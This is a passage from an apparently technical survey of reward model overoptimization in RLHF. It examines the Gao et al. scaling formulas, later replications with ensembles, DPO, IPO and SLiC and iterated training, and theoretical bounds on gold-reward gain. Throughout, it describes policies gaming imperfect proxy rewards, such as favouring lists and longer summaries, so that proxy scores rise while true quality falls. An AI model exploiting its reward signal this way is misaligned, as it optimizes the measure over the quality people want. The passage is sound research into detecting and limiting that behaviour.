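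Both formulas also fix the shape of the curve, and their coefficients only stretch it horizontally and vertically. If x is the distance divided by the distance at the peak, the gold gain divided by its maximum is x(2 − x) for best-of-n and x(1 − log x) for reinforcement learning. At twice the distance to the peak, best-of-n has lost all its gain, while reinforcement learning keeps 61% of its maximum gain. Neither formula can describe a curve that levels off permanently or falls and then rises again.

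### Larger proxies and more data

To isolate the effect of proxy size, Gao and colleagues kept the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and trained every proxy on 90,000 comparisons. Both best-of-n coefficients changed roughly logarithmically with the number of proxy parameters, so each tenfold increase in size changed a coefficient by about the same amount. For reinforcement learning, they could use the same α for every proxy and vary only β. Larger proxies had lower β with both methods.

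With α fixed, a lower β moves the reinforcement learning peak to a larger d, and also makes it higher whenever the peak is beyond d = 1. A developer who knew the trend in β could therefore predict the highest gold reward attainable with a proxy of a new size. Gao and colleagues made such predictions for best-of-n across the sizes they studied. But if β kept falling with the logarithm of proxy size, it would eventually become negative, and the formula would then have no peak. The trend must therefore change at some size if large proxies remain imperfect.

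Gao and colleagues studied the effect of the amount of data mainly with a 12-million-parameter proxy. More comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, although α and β changed less regularly with data than with proxy size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and optimizing against them barely improved the gold reward. Above that threshold, larger proxies improved more with additional data, but they didn't need substantially fewer comparisons to reach it. The paper warns that this last result contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal findings and may be specific to this setup.

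The threshold may have arisen because small datasets gave the proxies too few training steps. Gao and colleagues tested this by comparing proxies trained for four passes over 2,000 comparisons with proxies trained for one pass over 8,000. The validation loss, averaged over proxy sizes, measures how badly a proxy predicts held-out preferences, and random guessing gives 0.693.

| Training data | Passes | Validation loss |
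|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons | 1 | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons | 4 | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons | 1 | 0.655 |

Training the proxy reward models for four passes over the same comparisons did not change the gold reward after optimization, but using four times as many distinct comparisons improved it substantially.

Gao and colleagues also asked whether validation loss alone determines how well a proxy withstands optimization, regardless of the proxy's size and the amount of data it was trained on. At n = 1,000, they found only weak evidence that it does. Such a result would be useful because developers can measure validation loss before optimizing anything. But validation loss is an average over ordinary responses, and as the rare-response example above shows, such an average may reveal little about the responses that optimization selects.

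### A larger policy gained less but didn't overoptimize more

Gao and colleagues compared their usual policy with a 6-billion-parameter policy, using the same 12-million-parameter proxy for both. The larger policy started with better responses and improved less. The gold reward peaked at almost the same K for both policies, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward, although the researchers had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy faster. The larger policy also had a lower K after the same number of reinforcement learning steps. A 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results.

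Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend. If the pattern is general, the proxy's errors matter more than the policy's size in determining when to stop optimizing. Gao and colleagues suggest the pattern may arise because a larger policy only models the human-written answers more accurately, which improves the starting point without adding optimization pressure.

### Why reinforcement learning uses more KL

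Reinforcement learning needed more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it again. Gao and colleagues attribute this to how the methods search, since best-of-n stays close to the starting policy while PPO's changes accumulate over successive updates. Without a KL penalty, K grew approximately with the square of the number of training steps, so d, the horizontal axis of the reinforcement learning curves, is roughly proportional to training time.

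Reinforcement learning and best-of-n look more alike when the horizontal axis is the proxy reward, which both optimize. Even then, reinforcement learning initially had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward than best-of-n, but it later reached a higher peak gold reward.

### The KL penalty worked like early stopping

The main reinforcement learning experiments had no KL penalty. Bai and colleagues had used a penalty of 0.001 reward points per nat, which rarely subtracted more than 0.1 points from the reward. Gao and colleagues tested larger penalties separately, with a policy and proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. A larger penalty made training settle at a lower K but did not change the gold reward at any given K, so stopping sooner without a penalty would have given the same gold reward.

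The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given K. This fits the theory, because the policy that maximizes proxy reward minus a KL penalty is exponentially tilted, and tilting gives the highest proxy reward for its K. But the gold reward didn't rise, so optimizing the proxy more efficiently only widened the gap between proxy and gold reward at the same K.

Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. They mostly used default values for PPO, which itself limits how far each update moves from a recent policy. This limit slows the growth of K even when the explicit penalty is zero. It also seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and they didn't know why.

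### What the formula implies about retraining the proxy

Developers often collect new human comparisons from the optimized policy, train a new reward model on them, and continue. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the distances add up to d, and α and β stay the same in every round. Each round then contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

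R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The gold reward is βd log k higher than with a single round. The added term contains β but not α, so retraining reduces the later decline without changing the initial rate of improvement.

The formula's estimate of the peak is optimistic. With k rounds, the total peaks at k times the distance and k times the height, because each round reaches a full peak of its own. In the example with a peak of 1.48, four rounds would reach 5.9 standard deviations. At a fixed d, the total grows without limit as k increases, because shorter rounds stay nearer the origin, where the curve's slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues accept that the result must fail above some number of rounds, and they had not tested whether the coefficients stay constant or whether the distances add.

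### The proxy reward was harder to fit

The proxy reward mostly rose, but not always in a straight line. Bai and colleagues had found it roughly linear in d. Gao and colleagues saw something similar at larger distances, but they also saw a bend at small K and occasional outliers when the proxy or its dataset was very small. Their best-of-n curves bent slightly downwards throughout, enough to make a straight line a poor fit.

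Gao and colleagues also fitted the gold-reward formulas to the proxy reward. For best-of-n, this gave much lower values of β, as one would expect for a score that keeps rising. The coefficients again changed smoothly with proxy size. When extrapolated to larger K, however, the fits predicted systematically low values for both methods, and Gao and colleagues left a better formula to future work.

Gao and colleagues described the gold gain well, but without a reliable formula for the proxy gain, they could not predict the gap between proxy and gold reward at large K. If they underestimated the proxy gain, they would also underestimate the gap, even if their gold prediction were exactly right.

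## Do the curves reappear with newer models and other training methods?

Gao and colleagues used private GPT-3 models, so outside researchers could repeat the design but not the exact experiment. Later teams have tried public models, judges other than a gold reward model, and training methods with no separate reward model. Quality rose and then fell in most of these tests. It is less certain that the curves followed the 2022 formulas, because most teams plotted their curves without fitting the formulas to them.

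### The rise and fall in public models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* comes closest to repeating the original design. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a public family of language models. The proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter gold model came from AlpacaFarm, a public toolkit for simulating human feedback. Coste and colleagues generated comparisons from 46,000 prompts. In many runs they reversed a quarter of the labels, because human labellers often disagree at about that rate.

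In the closest repeat of the 2022 experiments, the gold reward rose and then fell with PPO, but the best-of-n result was less clear. With noise-free labels, as in 2022, the researchers found it difficult to see a decline up to n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats (d = 2.9), so they used noisy labels to make it visible. This doesn't contradict the 2022 formula, because a curve that peaks near or beyond d = 2.9 would show little decline within that range.

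The horizontal axis of Coste and colleagues' PPO plots is also unusual, because they estimated K as half the mean squared log ratio instead of the mean log ratio. The two agree for small changes, but in the three-response example above the squared version gives 0.47 nats where the true K is 0.37. The estimate is at least K²/2, because the mean of a square is never less than the square of the mean. If they applied the formula to whole responses, as they wrote it, a plotted value of 150 nats corresponds to a true K of at most 17. The curve would still have a peak, but its shape against d would be distorted, and its fitted coefficients wouldn't be comparable with the 2022 ones.

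*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports a gold curve, averaged over three PPO runs, that bends downwards for OPT, another public model family. The policy and proxy had 1.3 billion parameters each, and the gold model had 6.7 billion.

### Ensembles change the shape of the curve

Proxies trained with different random seeds may make different errors, so it should be harder for an optimizer to exploit all of them at once. Coste and colleagues trained five proxies on the same data and combined their scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n, the gold reward declined under the mean when the labels were noisy, but it didn't decline under the other two methods, with or without noisy labels.

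With PPO, the two conservative methods reduced the decline in gold reward but needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2, which substantially lowered the final gold reward. When the researchers extended noisy-label training from 3,000 steps to 10,000, the ensemble policies stayed close to their best gold reward. A curve that rises and then stays level doesn't fit either 2022 formula, because both must fall after their peak.

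Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), using human preference data. They pretrained five T5 models, from an older Google family, at each of three sizes between 220 million and 3 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each model five times as a reward model. They could then compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. They used a larger T5 reward model to evaluate the results. Each point on their reinforcement learning plots is a separate policy trained roughly to convergence at its own KL penalty, whereas the 2022 curves follow a policy during training.

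Best-of-n reached only n = 64, a KL divergence of 3.2 nats, and ensembles improved its results. For summaries ranked by the 3-billion-parameter reward models, the win rate against the starting policy was 85.3% with a single model, 87.3% with a fine-tuning ensemble and 90% with a pretraining ensemble. Reinforcement learning reached much larger divergences, where the judge's reward often fell while the training objective rose. This was most common with single reward models. With pretraining ensembles, it occurred only when the members had 220 million parameters.

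The choice of judge affected how much decline was visible. The T5 judge was trained on the same preferences as the proxies, so it may have shared their errors. When the judge was PaLM 2, a general-purpose Google model not trained on those preferences, the win rate dropped in more cases as K increased. This supports the earlier warning that a gold model similar to the proxy underestimates overoptimization.

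Sometimes every reward model in an ensemble made the same error. About 8% of the helpfulness responses in the preference data were formatted as lists, but after training against the ensemble the share was roughly 50%. Summaries doubled in length. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that, under certain assumptions, averaging n reward models brings the reward after optimization towards its ideal value at a rate of 1/√n. However, averaging can't remove an error that every model makes, so it doesn't prevent these lists and long summaries.

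### Training without a separate reward model

Direct alignment trains a policy on human comparisons without first training a reward model. It uses the fact that a reward can be recovered from its exponentially tilted policy π. The reward for a response y is τ log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] plus a constant for the prompt, where τ is the strength of the KL penalty. A policy therefore has an implicit reward, so the same network is both the policy and the proxy. Training can widen the margin m by which the preferred response's implicit reward exceeds the rejected one's.

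Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three versions. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has a loss of log(1 + exp(−m)), which keeps falling as the margin m grows. Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses (m − 1)², which rises again once the margin passes 1. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses max(0, 1 − m), which stays at zero once the margin reaches 1.

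They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, using seven values of τ. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset for 256 prompts. As K increased, the win rate rose and then fell for all three losses. Many runs with a weak penalty did best after training on only a quarter of the data. The 1-billion-parameter model declined almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

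In direct alignment, a larger policy is also a larger proxy, and larger proxies were more robust in 2022 too. The effect of model size therefore need not conflict with the 2022 finding that a larger policy peaked at almost the same K as a smaller one.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rates with the reinforcement learning formula, d(α − β log d). Its root-mean-square error was half that of a quadratic in K, but a quadratic in d did about as well. The results support using d rather than K as the horizontal axis, but they don't show that the decline is logarithmic. With 256 prompts, sampling error alone can move a win rate by about three percentage points, which makes similar curves hard to tell apart.

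The formula can't hold at large d, because the fitted curve falls to zero at e times the peak's d, or about 7.4 times its K, and then gives negative win rates. As printed, the formula also gives a win rate of zero at d = 0, though even an unoptimized model would win some comparisons. Equal gains in win rate also don't represent equal gains in quality. If the log-odds of winning equal the difference in reward, going from 90% to 95% takes the same increase in reward as going from 50% to 68%. The fitted α and β are therefore not comparable with coefficients for a gold reward.

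The same formula fit the win rates when Rafailov and colleagues replaced K with an estimate of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π). The square-root bound uses only K, so the fit can't be strong evidence for the mechanism behind the bound. In other plots, for Google's Gemma 2 2B and a dialogue dataset from Anthropic, the win rate again rose and then fell under DPO and SLiC. The researchers lacked the computing resources to test larger models.

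Part of the decline may have a different cause than in ordinary reinforcement learning. A direct-alignment loss depends only on the responses in the dataset, so many policies can have the same loss. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, equally likely at the start, and the data contain two contradictory comparisons between the first two. Any policy that gives those two equal probability minimizes the DPO loss, even if it puts almost all its probability on the third response, which is not in the data. In a small artificial task, Rafailov and colleagues found that training with each of the three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the dataset.

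### Validation scores don't predict the decline well

The 2022 experiments gave only weak evidence that a proxy's validation loss predicts how well it withstands optimization, and later results don't strengthen that evidence. Among Coste and colleagues' 44-million-parameter proxies, the one with the highest validation loss didn't overoptimize under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between the implicit reward's accuracy and the win rate for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both.

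Eisenstein and colleagues found that their preference reward models of a given size had nearly identical accuracy, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. Yet when two separately pretrained models scored the same 16 responses, they gave their highest scores to different responses more than half the time.

### Repeated rounds of training

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the proxy on responses from the optimized policy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated training with a gold reward model. Overoptimization decreased over successive rounds as the proxies came closer to the gold model, but improvements began to level off after three rounds.

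The formula predicts smaller gains from each additional round, but no plateau. At a fixed total distance, the benefit grows with log k, so a fourth round would still add about 40% as much as the second. The formula also assumes that distances add up across rounds, which doesn't fit the most robust method in the 2025 experiments because that method restarts from the base policy in each round.

### A 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons

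Aouad and colleagues asked how the best attainable gold reward depends on the amount of preference data. Their theorem, introduced earlier, caps the gain at the lower of σ√(2K) and a data limit of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Here M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of responses that are possible answers to a prompt. The K part of the proof repeats the derivation of the sub-Gaussian ceiling, for a reference policy that selects responses without access to the gold rewards.

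The part that concerns data uses the fact that choosing a response outside the comparisons gains nothing on average. The gain therefore can't exceed the mean of Z, the highest centered reward among compared responses that are possible answers to the prompt, with zero as a minimum. For every positive t, replacing the maximum by a sum gives

average of exp(tZ) ≤ 1 + 2pM × exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) × exp(t²σ²/2).

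The exponential of a mean is at most the mean of the exponential (Jensen's inequality), so the gain is then at most log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2. This is the expression from the sub-Gaussian derivation, with t in place of λ and log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the same minimization gives the data limit. Neither result depends on how developers train the proxy or on whether the labels are noisy.

To show that a policy can come close to the ceiling, the researchers compare every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses, which ranks the whole set. This set is much smaller than the 2M responses the ceiling allows, but the gain depends on the number of responses only through its logarithm. The guaranteed gain is therefore still within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling when K and the data are large.

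Aouad and colleagues used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and another 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model generated the responses. Each of 1,000 training prompts supplied 300 pairs, with no response in more than one pair. The researchers increased the number of training pairs, M, from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For best-of-N, they recorded the highest average gold gain across the values of N they tried. They also tested exponential tilting, which they approximated by reweighting the same responses.

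For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy with noise-free labels and best-of-N, a constant plus a multiple of √log M fit peak gain across ten dataset sizes with an R² of 0.992. Replacing √log M with log M gave an R² of 0.990, compared with 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. Returns clearly diminished much faster than a square-root law in M would predict, but the difference between √log M and log M was not statistically significant.

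The two forms are hard to separate because √log M only rises from 2.53 to 3.55 over the whole range, where it is almost a straight line when plotted against log M. If ten evenly spaced points followed √log M exactly, log M would still fit them with an R² of 0.998. The observed difference of 0.002 is about what the theory predicts, but a small error in one or two points could reverse it.

| Proxy size | Labels | R² for √log M | R² for log M | Adjusted p-value for the difference |
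|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Noise-free | 0.991 | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.708 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| 4 billion | Noise-free | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.002 |

These results are for tilting, and best-of-N gave similar ones. With noise-free labels, √log M fitted significantly better than log M for both larger proxies. For the 4-billion-parameter proxy, the gap in R² is 0.007, about three times what an exact √log M relationship would produce. Its gains may therefore have levelled off faster than the theory predicts, though ten points are too few to be sure. Adding noise reversed about a third of the labels and worsened every fit. With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better than √log M for the smallest proxy. The researchers didn't test noisy labels with the 4-billion-parameter proxy.

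The number of prompts and the number of training updates increased along with M. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset had two prompts and the largest had 1,000. Each update used 600 comparisons and training lasted one pass, so the proxy with the least data received one update and the proxy with the most received 500. The fit therefore can't separate the effect of more comparisons from the effects of more varied prompts or longer training.

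The experiment also departs from the theorem's assumptions. It used new test prompts and freshly sampled responses, so the observed gains must depend on the proxy generalizing between similar responses. The theorem rules this out by assuming that rewards are independent. In the proof, the ceiling was reachable because every pair of responses in a set was compared, but in the experiment each response was compared only once. Plots for four prompts also show that the gold scores weren't exactly normally distributed.

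It isn't clear that the amount of data set the theoretical limit in these tests. At N = 8,192, K is 8.0 nats. If p = 1, log(1 + 2pM) passes 8.0 at about 1,500 comparisons, and beyond that, more data doesn't raise the limit. For the data limit to apply up to 300,000 comparisons, p would have to be about 0.005 or less. Aouad and colleagues didn't estimate p, and the two free constants in their fit can compensate for a wide range of p values.

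They plotted gold reward for best-of-N at four dataset sizes but never fitted the gain against K, so their claim that the theory explains the square-root growth found in 2022 rests on the theorem.

### PPO and GRPO fall short of the best possible reward

Tilting a stored set of responses doesn't show what a trained policy would do. Monteiro Paes and colleagues trained policies with PPO and with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. On a safety task and a summarization task, they compared the reward gain at each K with an estimate of the highest possible gain. Best-of-n came close to that estimate, while PPO and GRPO stayed well below it. This is consistent with the 2022 finding that PPO needs more K than best-of-n for the same improvement. The comparison used the reward that the methods optimized, so it can't show whether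 a separate gold reward would have fallen.

The researchers estimated the limit by tilting a sample of reference responses. K can't exceed log n for a tilted sample of n responses, so a thousand responses per prompt would trace the limit only up to 6.9 nats. Reinforcement learning often reaches much higher values of K.

They also derived an exact formula for the gain of a tilted policy. The log ratio between the tilted and reference policies is λ times the reward, minus a constant. Averaging it under each policy and subtracting gives

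gain = [K + KL(π_ref ‖ π)] / λ.

The formula is compatible with the sub-Gaussian bound, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues say it disproves square-root scaling. For a normally distributed reward, the formula gives exactly σ√(2K), which equals the bound. It does rule out the stronger claim that the best possible gain follows √K for every reward distribution.

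## Do the measured curves agree with the bound?

A measured curve that stays below the bound of √2·σ·d is only weak evidence for the theory. A stricter test is to calculate the curve that a known distribution of scores would produce and compare its shape with the measured one. For best-of-n, the shape depends only on the reference policy and the two reward models.

### The reference policy fixes the proxy curve

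Let Q(u) be the proxy reward of a response at rank u under the reference policy. Best-of-n changes the density of the rank from 1 to n·uⁿ⁻¹ and changes nothing else, so

proxy gain = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × (n·uⁿ⁻¹ − 1) du.

A developer can therefore compute the proxy curve from samples of the reference policy, without gold labels. Experimenters plot every prompt at the same d for a given n, so averaging the prompts' curves gives the curve for the average of their Q functions. If the proxy reward were normally distributed at every prompt, the averaged curve would have the same shape as the curve for a single normal distribution, whatever the prompts' means and spreads.

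The table gives the gain divided by d, with the gain measured in standard deviations of the score. If the curve were a straight line through the origin, this ratio would be the same in every row.

| n | d | Uniform score | Normal score | Exponential score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 1.31 | 1.28 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.89 | 1.32 | 2.20 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.71 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
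| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.55 | 1.35 | 3.35 |

The gain per unit of d has the same ceiling for the uniform and normal scores, √2 or about 1.41, because σ equals the standard deviation for both. The normal score stays within about 10% of this ceiling throughout, and its curve is slightly convex because the gain per unit of d rises slowly. That gain tends to √2, since the expected maximum of n normal draws approaches √(2 log n) while d approaches √(log n), but it is still not very close at 60,000 samples. The uniform score satisfies the same bound, but its curve flattens because no response can score more than 1.73 standard deviations above the mean.

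So the bound alone can't explain why a proxy curve is nearly linear in d. The reward's tail must be neither too heavy nor too thin. Mroueh notes a lower bound on the gain for positive rewards whose tails aren't too thin. If the centered reward exceeds every positive threshold at least as often as the absolute value of some normal variable does, the best-of-n gain grows at least in proportion to √(log n) once n is large.

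### The measured proxy curve bends slightly the other way

The best-of-n proxy curves that Gao and colleagues measured were slightly concave, whereas a normally distributed score would have given slightly convex curves. Over the sampled range, the upper tail of the proxy reward therefore looks a little thinner than a normal tail. It can't be close to exponential, because the gain per unit of d for an exponential score more than doubles between n = 2 and n = 1,000. Prompts with few distinct answers would add to the concavity, since best-of-n soon finds the top answer and the score stops rising. A heavier tail that begins beyond the sampled responses would not affect the curve.

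The body of the distribution matters too, especially at small d. If n is treated as a continuous number just above 1, the density n·uⁿ⁻¹ is close to 1 + (n−1)(1 + log u). This is a small change of the kind Bai and colleagues analysed, and the initial slope is

√2 × (standard deviation of Q) × (correlation between Q(u) and log u).

The correlation is 0.90 for a normal score and 0.64 for an exponential one. It reaches 1 for a reversed exponential distribution, which has a long lower tail and a hard upper limit. Curves for scores with a longer lower tail therefore tend to start steeply and then bend.

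A later experiment by Aouad and colleagues gives some evidence of such skew. They plotted the gold scores of 8,192 responses to each of four prompts and found negative skewness in all four, from −0.22 to −0.75. These gold scores came from a different reward model, so they only suggest how the 2022 proxy scores may have been distributed. But a distribution with a negatively skewed body and a roughly normal upper tail would produce an early bend followed by nearly linear growth, which is what Gao and colleagues described. It would also explain why their proxy fits were too low at large K, because a parabola fitted to the early bend keeps bending after the real curve has straightened.

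### The gold curve can fall without breaking any ceiling

The same integral gives the gold gain if we replace Q(u) with g(u), the average gold reward of responses at proxy rank u. As n grows, the integral puts more weight on the highest ranks. The gold curve eventually falls if the responses the proxy ranks highest have a lower average gold reward than those ranked slightly below them.

At small d, the limit on any score's initial slope, √2 times its standard deviation within prompts, applies to the gold curve too. If gold and proxy rewards are jointly normal, the best-of-n slope starts at 1.28 standard deviations multiplied by their correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.64. In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial slope and can be checked directly. In the reinforcement learning formula, α is the gold gain at d = 1, because log 1 is zero, so the ceiling there requires α ≤ √2·σ_gold.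 (The formula's infinite slope at the origin does violate the bound at very small d.)

At larger KL divergences, gold reward can fall steeply even if the two rewards agree on 98% of responses. Suppose gold and proxy rewards are identical and standard normal, and then the top 1% of responses swap gold rewards with the bottom 1%, so that the best response becomes the worst. The swap changes neither reward's distribution, so the bounds on proxy gain, gold gain and gold loss stay the same. Best-of-10 still has a positive gold gain, about 1.03. Best-of-1,000 almost always picks from the top 1% by proxy reward, so the swap changes its gold gain from +3.24 to −3.24, close to the bound's minimum of −3.44.

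According to a theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025), the mean gold reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. It can therefore rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. Khalaf and colleagues call the rise and fall inevitable, but their theorem also allows the other three cases.

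The theorem is also too general as stated, because it covers every bounded, non-negative gold reward. One counterexample is a gold reward that is 1 for proxy ranks between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.999, and 0 elsewhere. Its mean under best-of-n is 0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This rises to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 near n = 45, and rises again to 0.63 at n = 1,000, so the curve turns twice. The conclusion holds if g(u) changes direction at most once. That seems plausible for an average over many prompts, but it is an assumption about the reward models and doesn't follow from how best-of-n works.

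### Why PPO falls further below the ceiling

The KL divergence of any policy splits into two parts:

K = K_score + K_rest.

K_score is the divergence between the distributions of the proxy reward under the optimized and reference policies. K_rest is the average divergence between the two policies among responses with the same proxy reward. Only the divergence measured by K_score can change the mean proxy reward, so the proxy gain is at most σ√(2K_score).

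Best-of-n and exponential tilting leave the relative probabilities of equally scored responses unchanged, so K_rest is zero. PPO may change them. If training makes a model settle on one of two equally likely, equally scored wordings in ten independent places, the KL divergence grows by 10 × log 2, or 6.9 nats, without changing the proxy reward. If only 8 of a policy's 50 nats came from changes in the score distribution, the policy could gain at most 4σ, while the bound at K = 50 would be 10σ.

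This is a precise version of the explanation Gao and colleagues gave for PPO's inefficiency, though they didn't report such a split. It also explains how a PPO proxy curve can be straight and still lie far below the ceiling. If a quarter of K always went into changing the score, and the policy used that quarter perfectly, its curve would be a straight line at half the height of the ceiling.

K_rest can raise or lower gold reward, because two responses with the same proxy reward can differ in quality and PPO can drift towards the better or the worse one. Best-of-n can't drift this way, so its gold curve depends only on g(u). A PPO gold curve also depends on the path training takes, which may be one reason the two methods need different formulas.

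### Independent noise doesn't produce a decline

Gao and colleagues explained the fall in gold reward using a taxonomy of Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant published in 2018. Its simplest category covers a proxy that equals the gold reward X plus independent noise Z. If both are normal with mean zero, the average gold reward of responses with proxy reward c is

c × Var(X) / [Var(X) + Var(Z)].

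The fraction is the covariance of X and X + Z, which is Var(X), divided by the variance of X + Z. With a gold variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, it is 0.8, so responses two units above the mean on the proxy average 1.6 units above the mean on gold. Selecting for high proxy scores also selects for positive noise, which accounts for the remaining 0.4. Gao and colleagues also proved an approximate version for normal gold rewards and noise confined to a narrow range.

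Under this identity, more optimization always raises the gold reward. More generally, if the noise has a log-concave density, as normal, uniform and exponential noise do, a higher proxy reward never lowers the expected gold reward, whatever the distribution of X. Gao and colleagues saw their gold curves fall, so they concluded that either the noise violated the assumptions or something else was happening.

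"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" proposes that noise selection would account for the difference between the slope of the proxy curve and α. The decline, β, would come mostly from the proxy failing on responses unlike those it was trained on. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

The reading of α has two problems. First, Gao and colleagues rescaled the proxies, bringing each closer to the scale on which an extra unit of proxy reward predicts an extra unit of gold reward. On that scale, a jointly normal proxy would show little or no gap between proxy and gold reward. If the slopes still differ after rescaling, either the rescaling was imperfect or the difference has another cause. Second, a single α fitted proxies of every size in reinforcement learning, but with jointly normal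 scores, a proxy that correlates better with the gold reward should have a higher α. PPO's unproductive changes may have hidden this difference.

The interpretation of β fits the evidence better, because larger proxies had lower β. For best-of-n, however, "unlike the training data" can only mean rare, since every selected response comes from the reference policy. The proxies in the size experiments trained on 90,000 comparisons, or about 180,000 responses if none repeated. Only about 180 of those would be in the top 0.1% for their prompts, and about three in the top 1/60,000. PPO, by contrast, can produce text that the reference policy would almost never write.

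Monteiro Paes and colleagues give an exact formula for the gold gain of a policy tilted toward the proxy reward. The gain equals the covariance, under the reference policy, between the gold reward and the weight exp(λ × proxy reward) divided by its mean. Differentiating with respect to λ shows that the mean gold reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between gold and proxy reward under the tilted policy. The mean gold reward peaks when that covariance reaches zero and falls once it becomes negative. A proxy can agree well with the gold reward on ordinary responses and still have a negative covariance with it among the responses that a strongly optimized policy produces.

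### Mroueh's penalty can't force a decline

Mroueh tries to derive the fall from the same inequality that gives the bound. Take a policy tilted towards the proxy with strength λ, and write M_proxy(λ) and M_gold(λ) for the moment-generating functions of the two centered scores under the reference policy. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality is an equality for the score that the policy is tilted towards, so

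proxy gain = [K + log M_proxy(λ)] / λ,

gold gain ≤ [K + log M_gold(λ)] / λ.

Combining these gives the first part of his Proposition 4:

gold gain ≤ proxy gain − [log M_proxy(λ) − log M_gold(λ)] / λ.

The last term acts as a penalty for overestimation. Mroueh then assumes that it is at least δK\*, where δ is a positive constant and K\* is the KL divergence of a different policy, the one tilted towards the gold reward with the same λ. Applying the sub-Gaussian ceiling to the proxy gain leads to

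gold gain ≤ σ√(2K) − δK\*.

If K\* equaled K, the right-hand side would be √2·σ·d − δd², which is the best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues with α = √2·σ and β = δ. But K\* belongs to a policy that nobody trained, and it can differ from K. In the earlier Gaussian example, where the gold reward and the error are independent standard normal variables, K\* is 4 when K is 8.

Even if one grants the assumption about overestimation, Proposition 4 doesn't explain the dip in gold reward, contrary to Mroueh's conclusion. The inequality for the gold gain holds for every policy with KL divergence K, including one that optimizes the gold reward directly. The ceiling in the proposition therefore can't be lower than the best gold gain attainable at K, and that best gain never decreases as K grows. Replacing the penalty with the smaller quantity δK\* only raises the ceiling. In the Gaussian example at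 K = 8, the first part of the proposition gives a ceiling of 5.66 − 1.41 = 4.24. The ordinary gold ceiling is lower, at 4, and the true gain is 2.83.

The proposition describes a plausible situation, in which the proxy's overestimation grows as the policy moves away from the reference. But the decline has to come from that overestimation, which Mroueh assumes rather than derives from the tails.

### Uniformly bounded errors have a bounded cost

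Mroueh's Proposition 5 assumes instead that the proxy and gold rewards never differ by more than ε for any response. The gold gain under best-of-n then differs from the proxy gain by at most

2ε × [n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1))].

The bracket is an upper bound on the total variation distance between the two policies, the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of responses. It is 0.25 at n = 2, 0.70 at n = 10 and 0.99 at n = 1,000. Because it stays below 1, the loss never exceeds 2ε. The proposition states only an upper bound on the gold gain, and that bound is higher than the proxy's ceiling. The lower bound in its proof is more useful to developers because it limits how far the gold reward can fall.

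A gold curve can still fall under this assumption, but only by a limited amount. Between any two values of n, the mean error can rise by at most 2ε, so the gold reward can lose at most 2ε minus whatever the proxy reward gained. The fitted best-of-n formula falls without limit, so it must eventually break this rule. Within the measured range, the rule is too loose to be very useful. In the riddle about something full of holes, the tornado answer had a proxy error of 1.23, so ε is at least that large. At n = 100, the error could then offset about 2.3 of the 2.5 that a standard normal proxy would gain.

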